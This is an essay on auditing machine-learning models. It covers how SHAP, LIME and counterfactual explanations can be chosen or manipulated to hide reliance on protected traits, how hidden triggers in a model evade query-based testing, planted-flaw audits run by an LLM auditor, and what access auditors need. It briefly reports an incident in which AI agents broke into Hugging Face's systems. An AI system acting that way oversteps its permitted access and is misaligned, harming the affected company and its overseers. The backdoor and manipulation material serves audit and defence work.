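Loftus and colleagues are right that a flat partial dependence curve does not show that the trait has no effect on people's scores. With the formula 10A, the curve for B is flat at 5, whatever causes A and B to be equal. If B causes A, changing a person's B from 0 to 1 would also change A and raise the score by 10. If A causes B, or something else causes both, changing B alone would not change the score. The model and the data are identical in each case, so an auditor cannot tell from queries or records which is true.

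But an auditor can answer some fairness questions without a causal model. The flat curve correctly answers whether the formula uses B, and comparing the groups' average scores shows whether their outcomes differ. She needs causal assumptions to say why the groups differ, or how much of the gap comes through a factor the law accepts, such as relevant work experience. These assumptions may also have to cover who is in the data. In the hiring simulation by Hansen and Loftus, 23% of one gender group applied and 63% of the other, so curves based on applicants could misrepresent job seekers as a whole.

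Using a causal model adds another choice, and a company accused of discrimination may prefer a model in which the protected trait causes nothing. An auditor who is unsure of the causal structure can report the result under each plausible version.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

These choices let a company report whichever result suits it. If its formula is 10A, it can use interventional SHAP and truthfully report that ethnicity contributed zero. It can switch to observational SHAP if its formula is 10B, which gives half the credit to the proxy. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) distinguishes this kind of selection from attacks that alter the model or its data.

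Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show how a company could choose the criterion after seeing the results. A lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. Two of the changes that would get her approved are:

- being male and earning 28,000 euros
- having a permanent job, earning 26,000 euros and being 31

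If the lender prefers explanations that change the fewest inputs, it should report the one that includes gender, which changes two inputs, while the other changes three. But the lender can instead say that it prefers the counterfactual closest to the woman, after rescaling income and age by their ranges among her and her five possible counterfactuals. The counterfactual that changes gender is then at a distance of 1.044 and the other is at 1.025, so the lender can leave gender out.

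Even choosing the change with the "smallest distance" leaves the lender to decide how to scale each feature. If it rescaled by wider ranges, such as 200,000 euros for income and 50 years for age, the change that includes gender would be very slightly closer. An honest report could use either scaling, and the explanation would not reveal that the lender had tried both.

### Attempts to remove the disagreement

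Some researchers try to combine explanations or make them agree. *WISCA* (2025) combines attributions from several methods into a consensus, after comparing five other ways to do this on six synthetic datasets. A consensus may reduce noise, but it cannot reconcile explanations that measure different things. For example, a plain average of the two SHAP results for 10A would give A 3.75 points and B 1.25, which describes neither what the formula uses nor how scores differ between groups.

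GRANITE instead looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree. For the lender with four kinds of applicant, the natural split is by debts, since income matters only when debts are low. This is more informative than a single average, but everyone in the high-debt region scores 30, so no input has any effect there. The applicant's region now explains the refusal, so the auditor must also report the split.

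*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation tools agree about it. This may help a developer, but an auditor has to assess the model the company uses. If a company trains for agreement, the auditor also loses disagreement as a possible warning sign, and tools that agree can still all miss the same fault.

### When disagreement is harmless

A common reply is that disagreement is harmless if everyone knows which question they are asking. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods make different assumptions about what importance means. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly concludes that neither interventional nor observational SHAP is right in general, and that the choice should depend on the use. This reply is fully convincing for 10A, since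 both calculations are correct and an auditor who knows the legal question can tell which one she needs.

Fixing the question works less well for settings that don't correspond to any question an auditor would ask. LIME, for example, requires a weight for similar applicants, but nobody needs to know the slope of income when those applicants count a quarter as much as the applicant himself. Fixing the question also doesn't eliminate estimation errors. To compute observational SHAP with 25 inputs, an auditor needs average scores for people who match the applicant on many inputs at once, and her sample may contain very few of them. She then has to estimate those averages with another model, and a second auditor may reasonably use a different one.

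The reply also holds only if someone chooses the question before seeing the answers. In an adversarial audit, the company has a strong incentive to choose it afterwards, so the tool's settings would have to be fixed in advance.

Disagreement between tools can be useful when the auditor runs them herself. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a typology of failures, notes that some researchers treat it as a starting point for auditing a model. If interventional SHAP assigns ethnicity a value of zero and observational SHAP assigns it 2.5, she learns that the formula ignores ethnicity but the scores still carry information about it. She then compares the groups' average scores and looks for the proxy.

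## Do queries alone find a model's faults, and when is more access needed?

An auditor with query access can test a model without explaining it first, as long as she can define a failure. For example, to test whether a lender's decisions depend on gender, she can submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender and count every pair that gets different decisions as a failure.

### How many clean tests are enough?

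Suppose she draws n pairs at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were e, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Once this chance falls to 5%, she can exclude a failure rate of e or more with 95% confidence. This takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

tests, which is 299 for a rate of 1% and **2,995 for a rate of 0.1%**. Each gender test uses two queries, so the lower rate takes 5,990 queries. If one pair fails, she needs about 4,740 pairs in total to exclude the same rate. No number of clean tests can show that the rate is exactly zero.

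The calculation starts from the assumption that the model fails too often, and a clean result rejects that assumption, so it can properly count in the lender's favour. However, the result covers only the average failure rate across all applicants. Among 2,995 random applicants, about 30 will come from a group that makes up 1% of the total. If none of those 30 tests fails, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of about 10% within the group, but not a much lower rate. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, she would have to test 2,995 applicants from that group.

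The test cases must also come from the same population as the real ones, which is hard to ensure without the company's records. Cen and Alur note that New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools allow invented test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The rules don't specify how to construct such data, so two auditors could invent different candidates and reach different conclusions about the same tool.

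Random testing is especially likely to miss rare triggers. Suppose a lender's software approves anyone who asks for exactly 41,237 euros, and one applicant in a million does. An auditor who submits 2,995 random applications has only a 0.3% chance of including that request. The auditor could correctly report a failure rate below 0.1% and still miss the trigger. Anyone who knows about the trigger can use it at will, so its rarity among ordinary applicants is a poor measure of the harm it could do.

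Artificial inputs make some triggers easier to find. If a model has 25 yes-or-no inputs and a trigger requires particular values of ten of them, it will fire on average once in 1,024 queries when each value is set by coin toss, however rare the combination is among real people. About 3,070 such queries will include it with 95% probability. If the trigger requires particular values of all 25 inputs, the auditor needs about 100 million queries for the same probability. She also has to recognise the output as wrong. Artificial inputs are useful for finding faults, but measuring how often those faults occur requires realistic inputs.

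### Planting faults to test the tools

An audit that finds no faults is more convincing if the same method has found known faults. Researchers can test this by planting faults in a model and checking which ones the method finds.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested feature attributions for images. They trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When given pictures of only sky or bamboo, the network classified 97% of them correctly, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

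The attributions generally revealed this fault. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background, using a similarity measure that gives identical maps a score of 1. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58, while random maps scored almost zero. Two gradient-based methods scored below 0.08, although they scored well against a more lenient map.

The attributions did not reveal wrong labels. When Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, the explanation for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a network trained with the correct label, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99.

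They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and decide whether to recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale. The testers saw each model's predictions and attributions from one of three gradient-based methods. They firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most testers noticed that the attributions highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, yet the median ratings were 2 or 3 out of 5 and some testers still recommended it. So even when an explanation exposes a fault, the reader may not act on it.

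### A blind test on stroke models

Liu and Yang used the same design to test an entire audit. They trained models on International Stroke Trial data from 19,435 patients in 36 countries to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs add up) and a neural network. They then made three flawed copies of each model, which gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

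The auditor was GPT-6 Astra. Its only tool was a calculator that ran code and returned the audited model's log-odds for any inputs Astra submitted. It had no access to weights, files or the internet. Astra was prompted to explain the model and list its problems and any unexpected relationships. The prompt did not mention that some models contained planted flaws. Astra audited each model three times, and a program judged its reports by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first run.

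| Planted flaw | Change to the model | Runs in which Astra found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpredicted subgroup | Log-odds 1.0 lower for patients who meet two or three conditions | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed effect | An established risk factor lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it, or the reverse | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | Log-odds 1.0 higher or lower above an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

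A drop of 1.0 in log-odds turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%, so these were large flaws. Astra found them in 69 of 72 runs. Its three runs on each model always gave the same result, so its success rate is better counted as 23 of 24 models (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

One flaw that Astra found affected only the roughly 1% of patients who were unconscious when they joined the trial. Random test cases would include few such patients, but an auditor can submit any case twice, changing only whether the patient is conscious. This makes a fault that depends on one input easy to find, however few people it affects, but faults that depend on an unknown combination of inputs are still difficult to find.

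The script, a purpose-written program that also used only queries, found all 24 flaws. It had more help than Astra, so this result doesn't show that it was the better auditor. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to design its own search and supply its own medical knowledge. But Astra's prompt also asked specifically about subgroups, effects in the wrong direction and abrupt steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether Astra would find a kind of flaw that the prompt didn't mention.

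Astra also wrote a surrogate formula for each model. These formulas had a mean R² of 0.976 on the later patients, compared with 0.959 for surrogates fitted by an analyst. Astra's formulas had about three times as many terms, which probably explains part of this advantage. The average error was 0.126 in log-odds for Astra and 0.186 for the analyst. For the neural networks, Astra's error averaged 0.269, enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 57%. A surrogate with a high R² across all patients may therefore still be too inaccurate for an individual patient near a treatment cut-off.

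The audits took a median of 16 minutes and 12 calls to the calculator. A single call could submit many patients, so the number of queries may have been far larger than 12. An auditor limited to a few hundred queries a day might not get the same results.

### Real faults and false alarms

Astra reported many problems besides the planted flaws. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed, whereas Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. The check used the model's average behaviour and, for steps and subgroups, required a change of at least 0.25 in log-odds.

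When Liu and Yang examined the 655 failed reports afterwards, they found that most weren't inventions:

- 412 described something real that was too small to pass, nearly always a step.
- 79 described behaviour that held for at least 5% of patients but not on average.
- 164 described something that the researchers could not find in the model.

The last group makes up 15% of the reports the program could check. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown is weaker evidence than the 60%. It still suggests that the main difficulty was deciding which real features of a model counted as problems. Boosting machines and tree models produce steps by design, and Astra listed about 20 problems per run for them, compared with 1.5 for the logistic regressions.

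The order of the list helped only when a serious flaw existed. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, Astra listed the planted flaw first. But it also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem on those lists passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 the researchers couldn't find it in the model at all. An auditor therefore can't infer from the top item that the model is seriously flawed, but she can check each item with further queries. Every report names the inputs involved, and reports of subgroups and steps also give the size of the supposed effect. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check the items before a person reads the list.

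The study has other limits. It is a preprint that covers one dataset and one language model. Astra's training data may have included published results from the trial, which is public and widely analysed. Liu and Yang recorded their plan in a private repository instead of a public registry.

### Why a faithful description may be wrong about the world

A report can pass every check against the model and still be wrong about patients. Only 11% of Astra's unexpected relationships held up in later patients, compared with 28% of those from a regression program that looked for patterns directly in the training data, although that program proposed only its strongest candidates.

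To compare the two lists more fairly, Liu and Yang first checked both against the training data and discarded the relationships that failed. Of those that remained, 33% of Astra's and 30% of the program's held up in later patients. Almost all of Astra's successful ones were also on the program's list. Most of the success therefore came from the check on patient data, and going through the model added few discoveries.

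Researchers often skip such a check. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. Of these, 42% clearly treated the explanations as facts about the data, for example by concluding that an input with positive SHAP values increases sales. Another 15% used wording that could be read this way.

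To show how SHAP values can mislead, Ragodos and colleagues simulated loan applications with an approval rule they had written themselves. They trained a neural network that was right about 86% of applications and computed SHAP values for an invented applicant, John. The value for being married was negative, although marriage slightly helps applicants under the true rule. SHAP also ranked John's record of late payments as the most important input, while the true rule gives the most weight to the credit score.

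These two errors probably have different causes. John is married and about half of the applicants aren't, so exact SHAP values for the true rule would have been positive for marriage. The network had probably learned this small effect wrongly, and more training data might correct it. The ranking could put late payments first for John even if the model were perfect, because SHAP values grow with an applicant's distance from the average, and John had no late payments while the average applicant had 12.

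Ragodos and colleagues found it promising to average the explanations of several accurate models, in the hope that their individual mistakes would cancel out. But models trained on similar data may share mistakes. In a companion study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained three networks on different resamples of the same simulated patients. All three contained a negative interaction between two laboratory values that was absent from the rule used to generate the patients' outcomes, so averaging the networks would not have removed it.

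Ragodos and colleagues conclude that explanations can be used to propose hypotheses about the world but not to confirm them. This matters whenever a company defends a model by explaining it. If a lender says that frequent house moves predict default and offers SHAP values as proof, it has shown only that its model treats frequent movers as risky.

### Does it help to see the weights?

The companion study also tested whether an auditor does better with access to a model's weights. Liu and Yang trained neural networks with 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths from a type of brain haemorrhage in simulated patients. In some networks they planted a relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, again had a calculator, which held either the network's weights and predictions or the predictions alone.

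Being able to compute helped Astra much more than seeing the weights. With the calculator, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, including 12 with only query access, and it raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. The strengths it measured were about equally accurate with and without the weights. With the weights in its prompt but no calculator, it did well on networks with 353 weights but found the relationship in only one of three runs on networks with 3,457.

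Liu and Yang also trained a network on biased records that left out many deaths of women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. It also raised one false alarm about an unbiased network when it had the weights, and none when it didn't. A short search program found the group in under a second, but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

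The stroke experiment gave a similar result. When Liu and Yang loaded the weights of the experiment's two clean neural networks into the calculator, the formulas' R² rose only from 0.947 to 0.951.

These results are fairly convincing for small models. None of the networks had more than 25 inputs, and an auditor can explore such a model thoroughly with queries. Nobody had designed the flaws to stay hidden, so the experiments don't show whether access to the weights would help an auditor find a trigger that fires only for one exact combination of inputs.

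Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested more directly how much extra access helps in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained neural networks to act as auditors, varying the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much access it had to the audited model's internals. One task was to estimate the gap between a small five-input classifier's average predictions for two groups. For this task, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the model's internals. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs.

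Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company and an auditor could sometimes trade one of these resources for another. A company that refuses to reveal its weights, for example, could offer more queries instead. Their experiments can show that a level of access is enough, but not that it is necessary, because a better auditing method might need less. They also trained their auditing networks on hundreds of models whose true gaps they knew, and a real auditor does not have such models.

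### The case for more access

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access as well as documentation, code and training data. Companies have resisted this. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Their arguments for more access vary in strength, and some apply mainly to very large models.

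A finite number of queries can't prove that a model has no faults unless the auditor makes further assumptions, as the trigger at 41,237 euros shows. Whether white-box access solves this problem depends on the model. An auditor who has the file of a decision tree can read every branch and would find the trigger immediately. The file of a large neural network also contains the trigger, but as part of a huge calculation that nobody can read directly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have thoroughly explained only how networks perform simple tasks, and that doing the same for larger systems remains an open problem. For large networks, white-box access therefore gives the auditor more ways to look for faults but doesn't guarantee that she'll find them all.

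With a model's weights, an auditor can compute gradients exactly and use them to find inputs that make the model fail. Estimating gradients from queries takes few queries for a lending model with 25 inputs, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has over 150,000 values, and a single step of the search would need about that many queries. White-box searches also find odd inputs that a person would be unlikely to think of. The argument for giving auditors the weights is very strong for models that take images or text, but much weaker for models with few tabular inputs.

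Casper and colleagues also argue that explanations based on queries are often unreliable and that white-box access allows better ones, but the evidence is mixed. Exact gradients are reliable for very small changes, but Integrated Gradients, which also uses the model's internals, mostly did about as well as guessing in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues found that some white-box methods gave explanations that did not depend on the weights in a network's later layers, so these methods couldn't detect damage there even with access to those weights.

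An auditor who can only query a complete system can't tell whether a refusal came from the model, from a filter in front of it, or from a rule that a manager added later. She can still show that the system treats two groups differently, but whoever has to fix it needs to know where the refusal came from.

Casper and colleagues say that queries do little to help correct faults, because training a model on the failed cases may leave the underlying problem in place. In the companion study by Liu and Yang, repairing the biased network was the only task that required its weights, and the task Astra did worst. The repair had to raise the log-odds of women farmers over 65 by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. Astra's best attempts with the calculator raised them by about 1.5, but also shifted the other patients' log-odds by 0.2 on average. Developers normally make the repairs and already have the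 weights, so the need for weights in repairs is a weak reason to give an outside auditor access to them.

Retraining a model on a few examples can bring out abilities that the developer tried to remove. This applies mostly to language models, as do auditors' tests for hidden objectives.

For ordinary prediction models, the need for documentation and data seems to be the strongest argument for giving auditors more than query access, because queries can't supply this information. In the companion study, Liu and Yang knew that the low predicted risk for women farmers over 65 came from missing deaths, because they had removed those deaths from the data themselves. A real auditor would find the same low predictions without knowing whether the records were wrong or these women really survived more often. To find out, she would have to know how hospitals recorded deaths and, if possible, compare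 the records with another source.

Documentation also shows what a company knew and when. Casper and colleagues note that auditors can use a company's internal test results to avoid repeating its work and to judge how it responded to problems. An auditor who finds a fault through queries alone cannot tell whether an employee had already reported it.

The main objection to giving auditors more access is that trade secrets may leak. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the model's weights, or work in a secure room at its offices. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly describes a "clean team", whose members see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions.

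Outside investigators may not even be able to query the model they are investigating. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only external investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Without query access, auditors can't repeat the behaviour they are investigating, so they depend on the records the company shows them.

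### Which claims can queries settle?

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim she is testing. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim, with a defined scope and criteria for deciding whether the claim holds. Its example is a claim that an image classifier stays accurate when the images contain a certain amount of noise. The auditor can add the noise to test images and count the errors, so queries and correctly labelled images are enough.

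| Claim | Are queries enough? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the applicant's gender changes fewer than 0.1% of decisions | Yes, at a stated level of confidence | A realistic sample of applicants |
| Two groups' approval rates differ by less than five percentage points | Yes, within a margin of error | A realistic sample that records each applicant's group |
| High debts always lower the score | Only if she can try every combination or knows a suitable limit on the model's behaviour | The model's file, if its form is simple enough to analyse |
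| No hidden trigger exists | Only if she can try every combination | The model's file, which may still not be enough for a large network |
| The patterns in the model are true of real people | No | Records of what happened to them |
| A fault comes from biased training records | No | The records and an account of how people collected them |
| The company did not know about a fault | No | Internal documents and test results |

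Checking the second claim can take more queries than it seems. If about half of the applicants in each group get approved, a sample of 770 people per group measures the gap to within about five percentage points. If the measured gap is four points and the limit is five, the auditor needs a margin of about one point, which takes roughly 19,200 people per group. She also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules don't let auditors of hiring tools infer a candidate's race or gender when the candidate hasn't reported it, so even a large file of past applications may contain too few usable cases.

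A single counterexample disproves a claim about everyone. If an auditor finds one applicant whose score rises when his debts rise, she has refuted the third claim in the table without needing the model's weights. Queries are therefore much better at proving that a model has a fault than at proving that it has none. A company that wants its model recognized as fault-free may have good reason to offer more access than an auditor would need to find a fault.

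Even a counterexample is valid only if the output is the audited model's response to that input. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditing network had to detect these false answers, and access to the model's internals helped it far more than extra queries did.

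## Can an auditor verify explanations supplied by the company under audit?

An auditor who runs her own queries mainly has to trust that the answers come from the audited model. If the company gives her finished explanations instead, she also has to trust its choice of method and settings. Bordt and colleagues argue that she shouldn't rely on such explanations in a dispute. Other researchers have looked for ways to check them using statistics, additional tests or cryptography.

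### Why a true explanation may still mislead

Bordt and colleagues start their argument from the purpose of explanations. People mainly want explanations so they can decide whether to trust a system, or act on a decision by contesting it or doing better next time, and a false explanation doesn't help them do either.

People who expect to deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to explain their decisions truthfully, because a lie could damage their trust in each other. But a loan refusal is often a single exchange, and the applicant usually can't test the bank's explanation. Bordt and colleagues think that most demands for explanations arise in adversarial settings like this one.

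Their next step is that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, which the bank could either reveal or conceal. Honest tools already disagree about the same decision, and the bank can choose the tool, its settings and the comparison data. It also chooses the model, often from several that are about equally accurate. Bordt and colleagues illustrate how much freedom this gives a company:

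- On German credit data, every person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement. A random forest with a similar error rate had none.

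The bank can therefore pick a harmless explanation from many plausible ones. A judge would struggle to reject it, because the bank computed it correctly by an accepted method. Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations are "either trivial or harmful" in adversarial settings.

The experiments show that companies often have many explanations to choose from, but not how often at least one of them hides discrimination. If all 100 counterfactuals mentioned gender, the bank could not choose one that concealed its use of gender. For the lender with two yes-or-no inputs, every change that gets the refused applicant approved includes lowering his debts, so no counterfactual could conceal that debts mattered.

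### Testing the decisions instead

An auditor who can query the model to check the company's explanations can also test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise her to ignore the explanations.

They argue that even access to the source code and training data wouldn't let an auditor verify the explanations. She could confirm that the company had run LIME without errors and with sensible settings, but she would still have no correct explanation to compare the result with. They also argue that explanations add nothing once she can query the model, though they don't claim that queries can settle every legal question.

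This is convincing when the auditor wants to know how the model decides. But if the company has a duty to explain its decisions to customers, she may have to audit the explanations themselves. Suppose a bank tells a customer that he would have received the loan if he had owed 5,000 euros less. The auditor can submit his application with that change, and if the model still refuses it, the bank has misinformed him. Comparing approval rates would not have revealed this.

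In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further than Bordt and colleagues and call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reasons the same way about different groups. They argue in part that observational data cannot establish this without causal assumptions. This is a good reason not to accept a company's explanations as proof of fairness. But an auditor with query access is not limited to observational data, because she can change the gender input herself. She still needs causal assumptions to examine proxies for gender.

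### Pooling explanations from many customers

Customers usually can't query the model, but a consumer group could collect the decisions and explanations they receive and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg work out how many the group would need. Their auditor has less than black-box access because she sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people and can't submit cases of her own.

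With R for an explanation's region and g for the simple rule that should match the model f inside it, they define three quantities:

- The **local loss** of an explanation is the share of people in R for whom g and f give different decisions.
- The **explainability loss** is the share of all people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a limit that the auditor sets.
- The **locality**, λ, is the smallest share of the population that falls in any explanation's region.

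The size of the region matters because a company could give each applicant a region containing only that applicant. The local loss would then be zero, but the explanation would reveal nothing beyond the decision.

For the two-input lender, the anchors are "high debts, so refused" and "low debts, so approved". Each rule covers half of all applicants, so λ is 0.5, and a sample of 100 people contains about 50 whose decisions can be used to test each rule. If each rule covered only one applicant in a million, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no two people covered by the same rule. The auditor would then be unable to check one person's explanation against another person's decision, and the company could make up its explanations without being caught.

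Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ. More precisely, whatever method she uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which a much smaller sample gives her a wrong estimate of the explainability loss at least a third of the time. They also prove that a sample of about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people is enough, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the relative error she tolerates in the limit γ, and ε₂ is the error she tolerates in the final share. Her method is to split the sample in two and use the people in one half to test the explanations given to the other. When λ is small, halving it doubles the sample she needs.

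They then show how small λ can become. In their example, a model has d inputs and the population is spread over three concentric spheres, with a third on each. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. A company tries to explain the decision for someone on the outer sphere with a linear rule, which separates approvals from refusals with a flat boundary. If the rule covers a large region, that region contains curved pieces of several spheres, which no flat boundary can separate well. Shrinking the region enough to avoid this problem leaves almost nobody in it, because with many inputs nearly all points on a sphere are far from any given one.

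By the theorem, every such rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. The last column below shows how many people an auditor would have to sample to expect 59 in the region, which was enough to confirm that an anchor had a precision of at least 0.95.

| Number of inputs | Largest share that an accurate rule can cover | People to sample |
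|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 177 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 4,779 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 69 billion |

With 20 inputs, the auditor would need several times as many people as are alive.

Real models may be much easier to explain than this one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose the gaps between the spheres to suit the number of inputs, and a nearly linear model could have an accurate linear rule covering nearly everyone. Their claim that regions are often too small in practice rests on the example and an argument about images, not on measurements of lending or hiring models. The argument about images is strong, since we can learn very little about other photographs from a map of the important pixels in one.

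They accept that an auditor can check anchors on tables with few inputs. Even then, she may need a large sample. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that predicted new arrests, the average anchor applied to 1.1% of people, so she would need a sample of about 5,400 to expect 59 people in that anchor's region. SHAP explanations don't define a region, so a consumer group could not test them this way.

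Explanations that pass the test may still mislead. The rule "people in this postcode get refused" could be entirely accurate even if the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore regard a low explainability loss as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

They see a third-party auditor with more access to the model as the only way forward. Even query access helps a great deal with small regions, because the auditor can create cases inside a region instead of waiting for customers to fall in it. But she has to make those cases realistic, and the model must treat them as it treats real customers.

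### Detecting unusual answers to queries

Researchers have shown that a company can manipulate both LIME and SHAP explanations to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive input such as race. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a way for an auditor with only query access to detect this manipulation. The method relies on the idea that a model should usually make similar decisions about similar cases, whether those cases are real or generated by an explanation tool.

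The auditor first collects realistic cases and records the model's decisions on them. For each altered case that the tool submits, she finds the most similar realistic cases and calculates

score = b / (a + b),

where a is the typical distance to those with the same decision and b is the typical distance to those with a different one. Suppose the model approves an altered case whose approved neighbours are at a distance of 3 and whose refused neighbours are at a distance of 1. The score is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, which is suspiciously low because the case looks more like the refused ones. She then compares the scores of the tool's queries with the scores of realistic cases that she had set aside. If the gap exceeds a threshold, she concludes that the model treats the tool's queries abnormally.

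Carmichael and Scheirer tested the method on COMPAS records, German credit data and US crime statistics. For each tool, they used three honest models and five manipulated ones. The method caught every manipulated model without a false alarm, provided the threshold was between 0 and 0.12 for SHAP or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME.

For LIME, the margin between honest and manipulated models is too narrow to be reassuring. An honest COMPAS model had a gap of 0.11, and two manipulated models for the crime data had gaps of 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer could find a threshold between them because they knew which models were honest, but an auditor facing a new model does not know where to set it. The results for SHAP are much more convincing because no honest model had a gap above zero.

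The method can also repair an explanation. It discards altered cases with low scores and draws new ones until the tool has enough. On the COMPAS data, this made race reappear among the most important inputs.

Collecting enough realistic cases may be difficult or expensive for an auditor, although the scoring worked almost as well on COMPAS with a tenth of the available training data. The auditor also needs many queries, which can be expensive and may alert the company. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test the case where a company manipulates only some of the answers. The models they tested followed very simple rules based on one or two inputs, so the method might raise more false alarms with complicated honest models.

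### Combining LIME and SHAP

Because LIME and SHAP fail under different conditions, *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combines them by multiplying each input's LIME value by its SHAP value. On COMPAS data, the product could identify the sensitive input under stronger manipulation than either tool could alone. As manipulation increased further, its accuracy declined gradually rather than suddenly.

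This is weak evidence that the combination is safe. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the combination against a model designed to deceive it, and a company that knew the auditor's method could design one. They also didn't test how well the product explains models that are not designed to deceive.

The product of a LIME slope and a SHAP value is hard to interpret even for an honest model. In the two-input lender's model, the refused applicant's debts have a slope of −20 under the equal-weight version of LIME and a SHAP value of −12.5, so their product is +250. For income, the product is 10 × 2.5 = +25. The ranking is reasonable, but the minus signs cancel, so the product doesn't show that debts lowered the score. An auditor could use it to decide which inputs to investigate, but she shouldn't give it to the applicant as a reason.

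### Scoring explanations against real cases

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, test an explanation by asking how well its most important inputs predict the model's decisions. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. Their method, AXE, works as follows:

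1. It takes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest for a case.
2. It finds the real cases that are most similar on those inputs alone.
3. It predicts the model's decision on the original case from its decisions on these neighbours.
4. It repeats this for every case and reports the share of correct predictions.

For the two-input lender, an explanation that names debts would score 100%, because the lender refuses everyone with high debts and approves everyone with low debts. One that names income would score about 50%, because each income group contains equal numbers of approvals and refusals.

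AXE needs only the cases, decisions and explanations, so a consumer group could use it without querying the model. It also does not use the model's answers to artificial cases, so it is immune to manipulation that affects only those answers.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that relied on race or gender but for which LIME or SHAP gave misleading explanations. They wrote the competing explanations themselves, each naming one input as the most important. AXE gave the true explanation the highest score for all ten models. Two older measures alter inputs and record how far the model's output moves; one failed for three of the models and the other for seven. For one German credit model, AXE gave 1.00 to the true explanation, which named gender, and 0.68 to the false one, which named a harmless input.

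The ten models shared one known type of manipulation and used a single input for real cases, which makes the true explanation unusually easy to recognise. AXE can't always determine when a model uses protected attributes, although Rawal and colleagues say it can. If ethnicity B always equals a proxy A, both predict the decisions equally well, so AXE gives A and B the same score whether the model computes 10A or 10B.

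An uninformative explanation can also score highly. If a lender refuses 95% of applicants, always predicting refusal is right 95% of the time, whatever input the explanation names. An auditor should therefore compare the explanation's score with the score of one that names a randomly chosen input.

### Proving that an explanation came from the model

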